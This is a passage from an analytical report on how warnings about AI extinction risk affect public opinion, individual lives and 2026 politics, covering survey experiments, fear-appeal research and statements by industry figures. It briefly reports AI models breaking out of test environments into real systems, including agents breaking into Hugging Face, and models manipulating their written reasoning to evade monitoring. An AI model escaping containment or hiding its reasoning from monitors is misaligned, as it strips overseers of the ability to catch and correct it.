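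Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection on 10,800 people and published the results as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style the same across topics.

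Participants then rated various risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. This is how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
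| AI could cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI could cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
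| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would meet that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-values allow for this.

The warnings raised existential concern slightly, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The average would rise by the same amount if 28 people in every hundred moved up one point and the rest stayed where they were. After reading about extinction, participants still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

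The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the threshold. The third, larger study found a slight rise instead. Its estimate and unadjusted p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely among Americans. But half the people in the second study were British, and the third doesn't show how British readers would react. All the other ratings of present harms either rose or stayed the same. Perhaps any alarming story about AI makes it seem more powerful, and therefore more dangerous in every way.

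This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry, so worrying more about one danger means worrying less about the other. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Five headlines are far fewer than people see over years of news coverage, and a warning that moves existential concern by a quarter of a point could hardly distract anyone much from other concerns. The comparison with people who read nothing also leaves out the limited space in a real newspaper, where a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software.

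Many critics are more worried about institutions than about readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and gives three to superintelligence, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members worry about deepfakes as much as ever. But alarm about extinction might persuade the committee to hold twenty days of hearings. A survey of readers can't show which is more common, but records of hearings, grants and news stories might.

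### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him on stage. The two surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

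Soares talked for about 13 minutes and the conversation lasted about 35, followed by questions from the audience. Kestin put counterarguments to him, including that language models may be easier to align with human aims because they learn from human writing. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

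The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because when people answer in ranges, a few people near the middle can move the median by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

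How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The obvious explanation is that arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before. Before the talk, familiarity had no clear relation to people's estimates, although the AI experts whom Field surveyed tended to worry more if they knew the safety literature. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but there were only ten of them, which is too few to tell. Even if experts had been as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard "a great deal", there would have been about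 an 8% chance that none of the ten did. Participants were also asked about their familiarity only after the event, when those who had just learned a lot might have concluded that they had known very little before.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Some people may have changed their answers because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they had just sat in a room full of worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and say that anonymous polling reduces but doesn't remove it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been less impressed than those who stayed.

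The audience had also chosen to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Soares also helped to measure the effect of his own talk, and he heads MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper discloses all of this. It shows that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an evening, though nobody surveyed this one again a month later. The audience also became more confident, with the share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rising from 17% to 28%.

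### Which warnings people say would move them

Campaigners are more interested in what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. To find which messages would be most likely to do this, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, fifteen times, and picked the most and least compelling.

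Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. In most demographic groups existential risk ranked last or second to last, and its highest rank was fourth, among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the lowest-ranked one has no effect. A warning about extinction might persuade many people to sign a petition and still always rank below a warning about their children. The test also didn't require anyone to sign anything. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can pull down the whole theme's ranking, as happened to mental health when people disliked a message about an AI therapist. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to look for what works, but also a favourite strategy to defend.

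In their focus groups, however, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can therefore outperform the others in a test and still lead people to retrain rather than contact Congress.

Even so, the ranking fits other evidence. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and found that daily worry about AI was more closely linked to expecting general harm from it than to expecting extinction. The organisation suggested that everyday harms may be easier to imagine and people may feel they have more control over them.

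Campaigners may be able to combine warnings about present harms and future catastrophes. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. It started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and then turned to future catastrophes. The tests had no control group, so they don't show whether the order mattered or whether mentioning future catastrophes added anything.

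### Fast against gradual

Published experiments on AI warnings do not appear to have compared warnings about a fast takeoff with warnings about a gradual one, or to have measured hopelessness. The claim that the prospect of a fast takeoff in particular makes people give up is therefore untested.

Field's small experiment is the closest thing to a test. In it, Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future moved AI experts no more than an ordinary news article did. Some of their written comments suggest why. One expert said that the predictions of huge improvements within a set number of years sounded too much like Kurzweil's books, and another said that nobody with "a scientific brain" extrapolates like that from a graph. The experts responded more favourably to the extract by Stuart Russell, which summarised the case for worry without a dramatic timeline.

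The public may find a fast takeoff hard to believe for a different reason. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people badly underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but most people would guess far less. They argue that this makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to many readers and easy to dismiss. If so, a fast-takeoff warning would produce more disbelief than despair, but they didn't test this.

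A short explanation without a scenario may work better with newcomers. In a pilot study described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson gave people a three-minute article that explained superintelligence through Ajeya Cotra's story about a child in charge of a business. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages alone don't show how many people would have said the same after reading any article about AI.

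### What fear appeals do in health campaigns

Psychologists have tested frightening messages about topics other than AI for about seventy years. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. In each study, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder message or none. The studies measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

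On average the frightening messages worked, with an effect size (d) of 0.29. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The average person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Field would have needed about 190 readers for each text to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, but he had about 20.

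Messages that included an efficacy statement, such as an assurance that the recommended action works, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. In one of the studies, on HIV, some people read that condoms prevent infection, and others that infection is possible even with a condom. The effect was 0.76 with the first message and −0.19 with the second, though each figure comes from only 30 people.

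Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired on average. This counts against the strongest reading of Witte's model, in which a threat without a remedy makes people less willing to act. They also found that highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison.

Mentioning death didn't ruin a message either, although Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people shut out reminders of their own mortality might suggest it would. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages worked whether or not they mentioned death. The average effect was 0.16 for those that did and 0.34 for those that didn't, but the intervals overlap. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves discuss a case that is awkward for their theory, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which was about nuclear war and affected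 public opinion. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Some psychologists still argue that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes this dispute as going back decades. A 2013 review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which looked only at behaviour, found no clear overall effect in eight comparisons. The disagreement is partly about which outcomes to measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the fear appeal made no difference.

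Even if fear works in health campaigns, it may not work for AI. A smoker can cut their own risk of cancer by quitting, but nobody can cut their own risk from an intelligence explosion in that way, because it depends on companies and governments. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) suggests that this difference matters. In 158 comparisons, telling people that they were able to take the recommended action added nothing detectable, but messages saying that the action would work had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that left this out. A campaigner can honestly say that writing to a representative is easy, but can't promise that it will prevent a catastrophe in the way a doctor can say that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus.

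The figures for threats that people can only avert together are few and inconsistent. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals had an effect of 0.06 for the environment and society, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found the reverse order, with 0.24 for the environment and society and 0.16 for cancer. The two analyses share many of their studies, but the later one left out attitudes and adjusted for the efficacy statements in each message. Fear about a shared threat may change what people think more than what they intend to do. A few new studies could overturn either figure, since one rests on 11 comparisons and the other on 13 samples.

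## Personal accounts from people who expect a fast takeoff

The experiments on warnings lasted between a few minutes and an evening, but some people have spent most of their adult lives expecting superintelligence within years. Most of what is known about them comes from interviews, blog posts and news stories. These accounts are good evidence of how individuals reacted and how they explain their reactions, but they don't reliably show how common those reactions are, because journalists look for striking cases and people who carry on as normal rarely write about it.

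### Savings

In August 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that Nate Soares doesn't put money into a retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar answer. He expects machines to do all the work by the time he could draw a pension, if people are still alive.

Soares's reason is sound only if catastrophe is fairly likely. Suppose £1,000 saved today grows by 4% a year after inflation. In thirty years it will be worth about £3,240, so on average saving the money is better than spending it now unless the chance that it will be useless by then is above about 69%. This ignores how much more a poor pensioner needs the money than a well-paid researcher does. Soares thinks the danger is above that level, but most people who worry about AI don't.

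Full automation is a weaker reason to stop saving, and might be a reason to save more. If people survive but nobody can earn a wage, those who own shares could be much better off than those who don't. Hendrycks's answer makes sense if he also expects governments to provide for everyone, or money to stop mattering.

Neither man is in despair as defined here. Both work full time on reducing the risk.

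### Study and careers

*Forbes* found students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AI. Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023, said she had worried that she might not live to graduate. She took a job as a technical writer at Hendrycks's organisation. Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate, argued that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at university is a year lost from a short working life.

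These students were unusually employable, and some went straight into AI safety jobs. Leaving university without a job offer is a much bigger gamble on the forecast being right.

Far more people change their career plans because of more ordinary fears about AI. According to techUK's *AI career anxiety is rising faster than job losses* (2026), 13% of British students and people early in their careers had changed their plans because of AI, up from 10% a year before, and another third were considering it. The article is about AI taking jobs and doesn't mention a takeoff. An observer may not be able to distinguish a student who drops law because a chatbot can draft contracts from one who drops it because they expect superintelligence by 2030.

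### Coxon's colleagues and their plans

The best-known account of private preparations is second-hand. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic in protest, told the BBC on 13 September 2026 that people at AI companies were "genuinely frightened". *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) reports him saying that colleagues were quietly making backup plans, and that some were thinking of buying property in the countryside because they feared instability. According to SmarterArticles, when the BBC asked for a timeline, Coxon gave two years for the worst case and six months to a year for a scenario in which swarms of AI agents cause havoc.

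A house in the country would not protect its owner from a superintelligence that killed everyone, so anyone buying one for safety presumably expects something survivable, such as riots, power cuts or a collapse of the internet. The plans are therefore better evidence that some staff fear a few chaotic years than that they expect extinction.

Hougaard (2026) adds in *Forlod sit job i protest*, a report for the Danish newspaper B.T., that several of Coxon's former colleagues worried every day about the consequences of their work. Coxon said that staff meant it when they asked for regulation, because they felt trapped in a race. The article's opening summary has him claiming that all employees of AI companies are deeply worried, but none of the remarks quoted in the article support this.

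Coxon knew these people and had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is no good reason to doubt that the conversations took place. But he didn't say how many colleagues he meant, and "thinking of buying" could mean anything from a joke to a visit to an estate agent. He had also just quit his job over the danger, so frightened colleagues may have been more likely to confide in him. He said most researchers still hoped that AI would bring benefits such as progress against disease, but worried about what might happen before it did.

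### Children

*Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes Molly Kinder walking home that September after leaving her children at primary school. She was scrolling through posts in which AI insiders said the technology could cause human extinction, and she stopped suddenly in the street. Kinder already knew the subject well, since she studies AI's effects on work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. She might have read the same warnings calmly at her desk, but they seem to have affected her differently when she had just dropped off her children.

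Julia Wise has worked for many years in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. In her 2024 essay *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she wrote that she couldn't tell whether life was about to get much darker or much brighter, and wondered what she should do differently as a mother. The question is hard because the best way to raise a child depends on which future arrives. Music practice and exam preparation are useful in an ordinary future, but if there are only a few years left, a parent might prefer to spend the afternoon at the beach.

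Some people also ask on forums whether they should have children. A few posts can't show whether fear of AI has changed how many children people have. People decide against parenthood for many reasons at once, including money and the lack of a partner, and someone who is asked to explain the decision years later may name the reason that seems most serious by then.

### Burnout and support among safety researchers

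People who work on AI safety have been discussing its emotional cost among themselves for years. In 2023 Chris Scammell and a co-author posted a long list of mental-health resources for them on LessWrong, including therapists and essays by people who had struggled. AI Safety Support, a nonprofit, offered free health coaching to people in the field. These services probably exist because some people wanted them, but they don't show how many researchers are distressed or whether they are worse off than, say, junior doctors.

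In a 2022 post, Anna Salamon, who has run rationality workshops attended by many people in the field, described one way the belief might wear people down, comparing AI risk with an emergency. In a real emergency it makes sense to drop everything, because it will be over in hours and you can pick things up again afterwards. People who treat AI the same way stop making slow investments in themselves and their interests, and then the emergency goes on for ten years. She thought this made them worse at the work as well as less happy. The advice applies less well to someone who really has only a year left, but many people who have burned out over AI since the early 2010s thought time was short and had more than they expected.

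Later that year, a LessWrong writer called Valentine offered a more contentious explanation. He argued that some readers' fear came from an older distress, which they had attached to stories about AI doom. He advised them to calm down before trying to save the world. Some commenters found this a relief, but others objected that he was diagnosing strangers and that being upset is reasonable if the danger is real.

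Nobody can settle that disagreement from testimony. An anxious person who becomes more anxious after reading about AI will sincerely say that AI is the cause, and so will someone who was cheerful before. AI safety work can also be exhausting for reasons unrelated to extinction. Many safety researchers have lived on short grants, competed for a small number of posts and worked on problems where it is hard to tell whether they are making progress. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare safety researchers who expect a catastrophe with people who do similar work under similar conditions but don't expect one.

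### From fear to work and protest

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most-cited computer scientists in the world, moved his research to AI safety in his late fifties. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt lost about his life's work. He has since said that he thought about his young grandson and wasn't sure the boy would have a life in twenty years. Bengio has written that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might be harmful, which he thinks partly explains why he took so long to change direction. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design AI without goals of its own.

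Bengio could act on his fear in a way that most frightened people can't, because he is well known and funders were willing to back him. In Witte's terms, he had high efficacy as well as high fear. His case fits the theory, but so would that of almost any famous scientist who became worried, and it does little to predict what a bus driver with the same beliefs would do.

Three men went on hunger strike in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and called on the company to stop racing towards more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after a week, and Sheremet stopped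 after sixteen days. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

A hunger strike implies some hope, since it makes sense only if the people it is aimed at might change their minds. Reichstadter's beliefs about AI were also not the only cause of his strike. In 2022 he had climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the loss of abortion rights, so he was already willing to take personal risks for a cause. Fear of AI may explain the subject of his protest better than the form it took.

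News organisations have linked a few threats and attacks to the same fear. *Wired* reported that OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence and had broken with him. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors said the man they charged was carrying a document warning of human extinction from AI. Campaigners against AI development condemned the attack.

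These cases matter to anyone responsible for the safety of AI companies' staff, but they can't show that expecting extinction makes people violent. More than 100,000 people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and any movement that large will probably include a few people who are dangerous for other reasons.

### Tao Lin's calm

Tao Lin works on safeguards at Anthropic. In November 2026 he gave an hour-long interview to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, and it spread widely because of how he spoke. *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as expecting people to lose their current jobs, move briefly into new ones, and then depend on the state with "no hope of ever finding employment again". Lin put the chance of an AI takeover at less than 50%.

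When the interviewer suggested that people would be angry, Lin agreed that they should be, at him and at everyone else developing AI. But he said the anger needn't worry him: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Teslo compares his tone to that of someone reporting the weather. She thinks viewers could see it as indifference, or as what naturally happens in a small group of similar people who are racing to build something and want to get it right.

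Both readings go beyond what an interview can support. People often sound flat when they talk about something frightening that they have discussed many times, as surgeons and soldiers do. Lin isn't complacent in the sense used here, because he doesn't say that no action is needed and his own job is to make AI safer. He describes distance from the people affected and gives the ordinary reason that he doesn't know any of them.

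Wilkins suspects a simpler, financial motive. Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, its employees are partly paid in shares, and frightening claims about a product's power can attract investors. That is a fair reason not to take Lin's forecast on trust, but it explains less convincingly why he would tell the public to be angry with him, since that would usually be poor marketing.

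### Waiting for AI to fix everything

Ray Kurzweil organises his daily life around the hope that AI will end ageing. He has said that he takes dozens of pills a day, and once took more than two hundred, to stay alive until medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. He thinks this will happen in about 2030. He expects a gradual takeoff, but his case shows that optimists about AI also reorganise their lives around it.

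Others draw the political conclusion that AI should not be slowed down. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing it would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. The argument has some force, because about 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would end nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose up to 60 million lives. But 60 million is only 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive, so if a year of extra safety work cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the delay would save more lives than it lost. An optimist who wants to hurry therefore has to believe both that the benefits of AI will be enormous and that the extra year would achieve very little.

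### Questionnaire studies of anxiety

Psychologists have begun to measure anxiety about AI, but rarely the kind that a fast takeoff might cause. In a 2024 study in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues gave 300 people in Saudi Arabia a questionnaire based on the theologian Paul Tillich's account of existential anxiety. They reported that 96% feared death in connection with AI and 79% felt a sense of emptiness.

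Those figures more likely show that people agreed with the statements put to them, as they do in opinion polls, than that they were seriously distressed. Otherwise, almost everyone in the sample would have been in serious distress. Participants answered the questions only once and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether AI made anyone anxious. An anxious person might well have given similar answers about war or illness.

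A more established questionnaire, which Wang and Wang developed with about 300 people in Taiwan, has 21 items about having to learn to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse or malfunction, and the unsettling look of humanlike robots. Someone who lies awake worrying about human extinction but likes using AI at work could score fairly low.

Research on climate change offers a better model. In 2021 Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries how worried they were about the climate, and whether their feelings about it interfered with things such as sleep, work and relationships. Of the respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried, more than 45% said their feelings harmed their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children. Those answers are self-reports as well, but asking about both worry and its effects helps distinguish people who are worried from people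 whose worry disrupts their lives. A similar survey on AI could also include questions about how fast respondents expect a takeoff to be, and whether they were anxious before they heard of one.

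## September 2026: how the fear entered politics

Before 2026, the fear of self-improving AI had changed some people's careers and savings plans but had little effect on politics. Between July and November of that year, employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow the technology down, two members of Congress drafted a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump signed a safety accord with six companies. Several causes of this change were at work before the most famous warning appeared.

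### The July statement

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They said this effort was needed because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

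Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Its request was mild enough to attract people with very different expectations. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. A later copy, by then signed by 1,386 people, included a comment from Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. He also wrote of "the coming intelligence explosion", but he expected people to enjoy its benefits if they built the tools in time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that a badly designed slowdown could make things worse.

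That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced, about a week apart, that their AI models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than the statement he had signed in July. According to *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026), he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. One reason was that OpenAI was losing its main way of catching bad behaviour, which is to monitor the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

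Pachocki plans to solve this mainly by building an automated AI researcher that would develop better safeguards. The same system could speed up the progress he wants to slow, so his plan depends on it improving safety faster than capability.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later, on 8 September. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He accused both of rushing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". He was also giving up work in AI.

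Coxon's argument was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, but he didn't say it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He believed researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

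Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, adds that Coxon accused Anthropic of racing because it believed it was the only responsible company. That belief would be enough to keep a race going. If two companies each think they are the safer one, each has a reason to build advanced AI first, even if neither is careless.

Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within a day. Some news stories reported this as 100 million people, but one person can account for many views. The journalist Derek Thompson was already drafting an essay about why AI companies build something they say might destroy the world. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes dozens of politicians in the US and elsewhere responding to the resignation by calling for new safety rules.

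The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He worried specifically about superintelligence from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

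Christiano, who has long expected a gradual takeoff, joined OpenAI's board the same day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him expressing the same fear of a rapid cycle of self-improvement. He expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and said most people could then die.

### What 10% means inside and outside a laboratory

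Hubinger's number was not unusual. Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei's p(doom) was 25%. This time, though, the number came from the person in charge of the problem at a leading company, who also admitted that the company had no plan.

According to Axios, a 10% estimate can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Researchers also hear it alongside their colleagues' estimates, and it sounds moderate compared with Yudkowsky's 95%.

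Most other people compare Hubinger's estimate with the risks they already know. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Nobody would want that aircraft built. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105). The average American's chance of dying from any cause in a given year is also roughly 1%, so Hubinger's estimate would about double it.

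The aircraft comparison is misleading in one way. Engineers can estimate the risk of flying from millions of flights, but there is no comparable record of what happens to civilisations that build superintelligence. Hubinger's 10% is his own degree of belief, and another researcher with the same evidence might say 1% or 40%.

Even so, the public's alarm isn't simply a misunderstanding. A council should close a bridge if an engineer puts its chance of collapsing at 10%, whether that figure comes from careful tests or is a guess by someone who knows little about the bridge. Uncertainty is a reason to distrust the exact number, but it doesn't make the danger acceptable. A better objection to the comparison is that whoever stops developing AI has to worry that a rival will build a more dangerous system, while a council that closes a bridge has no similar worry.

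In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, Amodei objected to a different misunderstanding. He wrote that the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, though people sometimes imagine AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In Witte's terms, people have little efficacy if they hear 10% as a fixed chance, but they have a reason to act if they think their actions could make it 5% or 20%. Hubinger's short post could be read either way.

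### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, although in January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

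METR's assessment in November partly supported his first reason, finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. His forecast about the internet was less certain, but if no agents come close to that ability by September 2027, he will have been wrong about the pace or the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to check the companies' promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian countries, especially China.

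ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint rules for testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make everyone much safer.

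Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two. But he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. If that lead is close to the four-month gap between open and closed models, companies in democracies could gain only about four months by acting alone. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that hold Chinese companies back.

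He also defended not having supported a pause in 2023. At the time, models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone significantly, so he thought studying them for signs of future danger would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is weaker as an argument about politics, because he says more time now would help societies decide how to use AI, and three more years would have helped with that too.

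The heads of rival companies agreed with Amodei within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), his essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, and that it would let in outside evaluators too.

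None of them said how much slower they would go. It is easy to agree that everyone should slow down together, and the agreement binds no one until someone sets a limit. Thompson had noticed the same pattern before Coxon resigned. He wrote that AI's leaders seemed to be begging the world to make them brake while pressing the accelerator as hard as they could.

### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the idea the following day. Speaking at his golf resort in Ireland, he said that unnamed "negative forces" were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails. But CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that by Monday he claimed all the country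 needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". This comes close to complacency as defined here.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some safety measures" and a meeting with the industry's leaders, but told CNN that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into regulation, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

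Sacks had a point, since any company could have slowed down immediately. But a company that stops alone may only lose its place to a less careful rival, which is why the July signatories had asked for help with coordination. Amodei added that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

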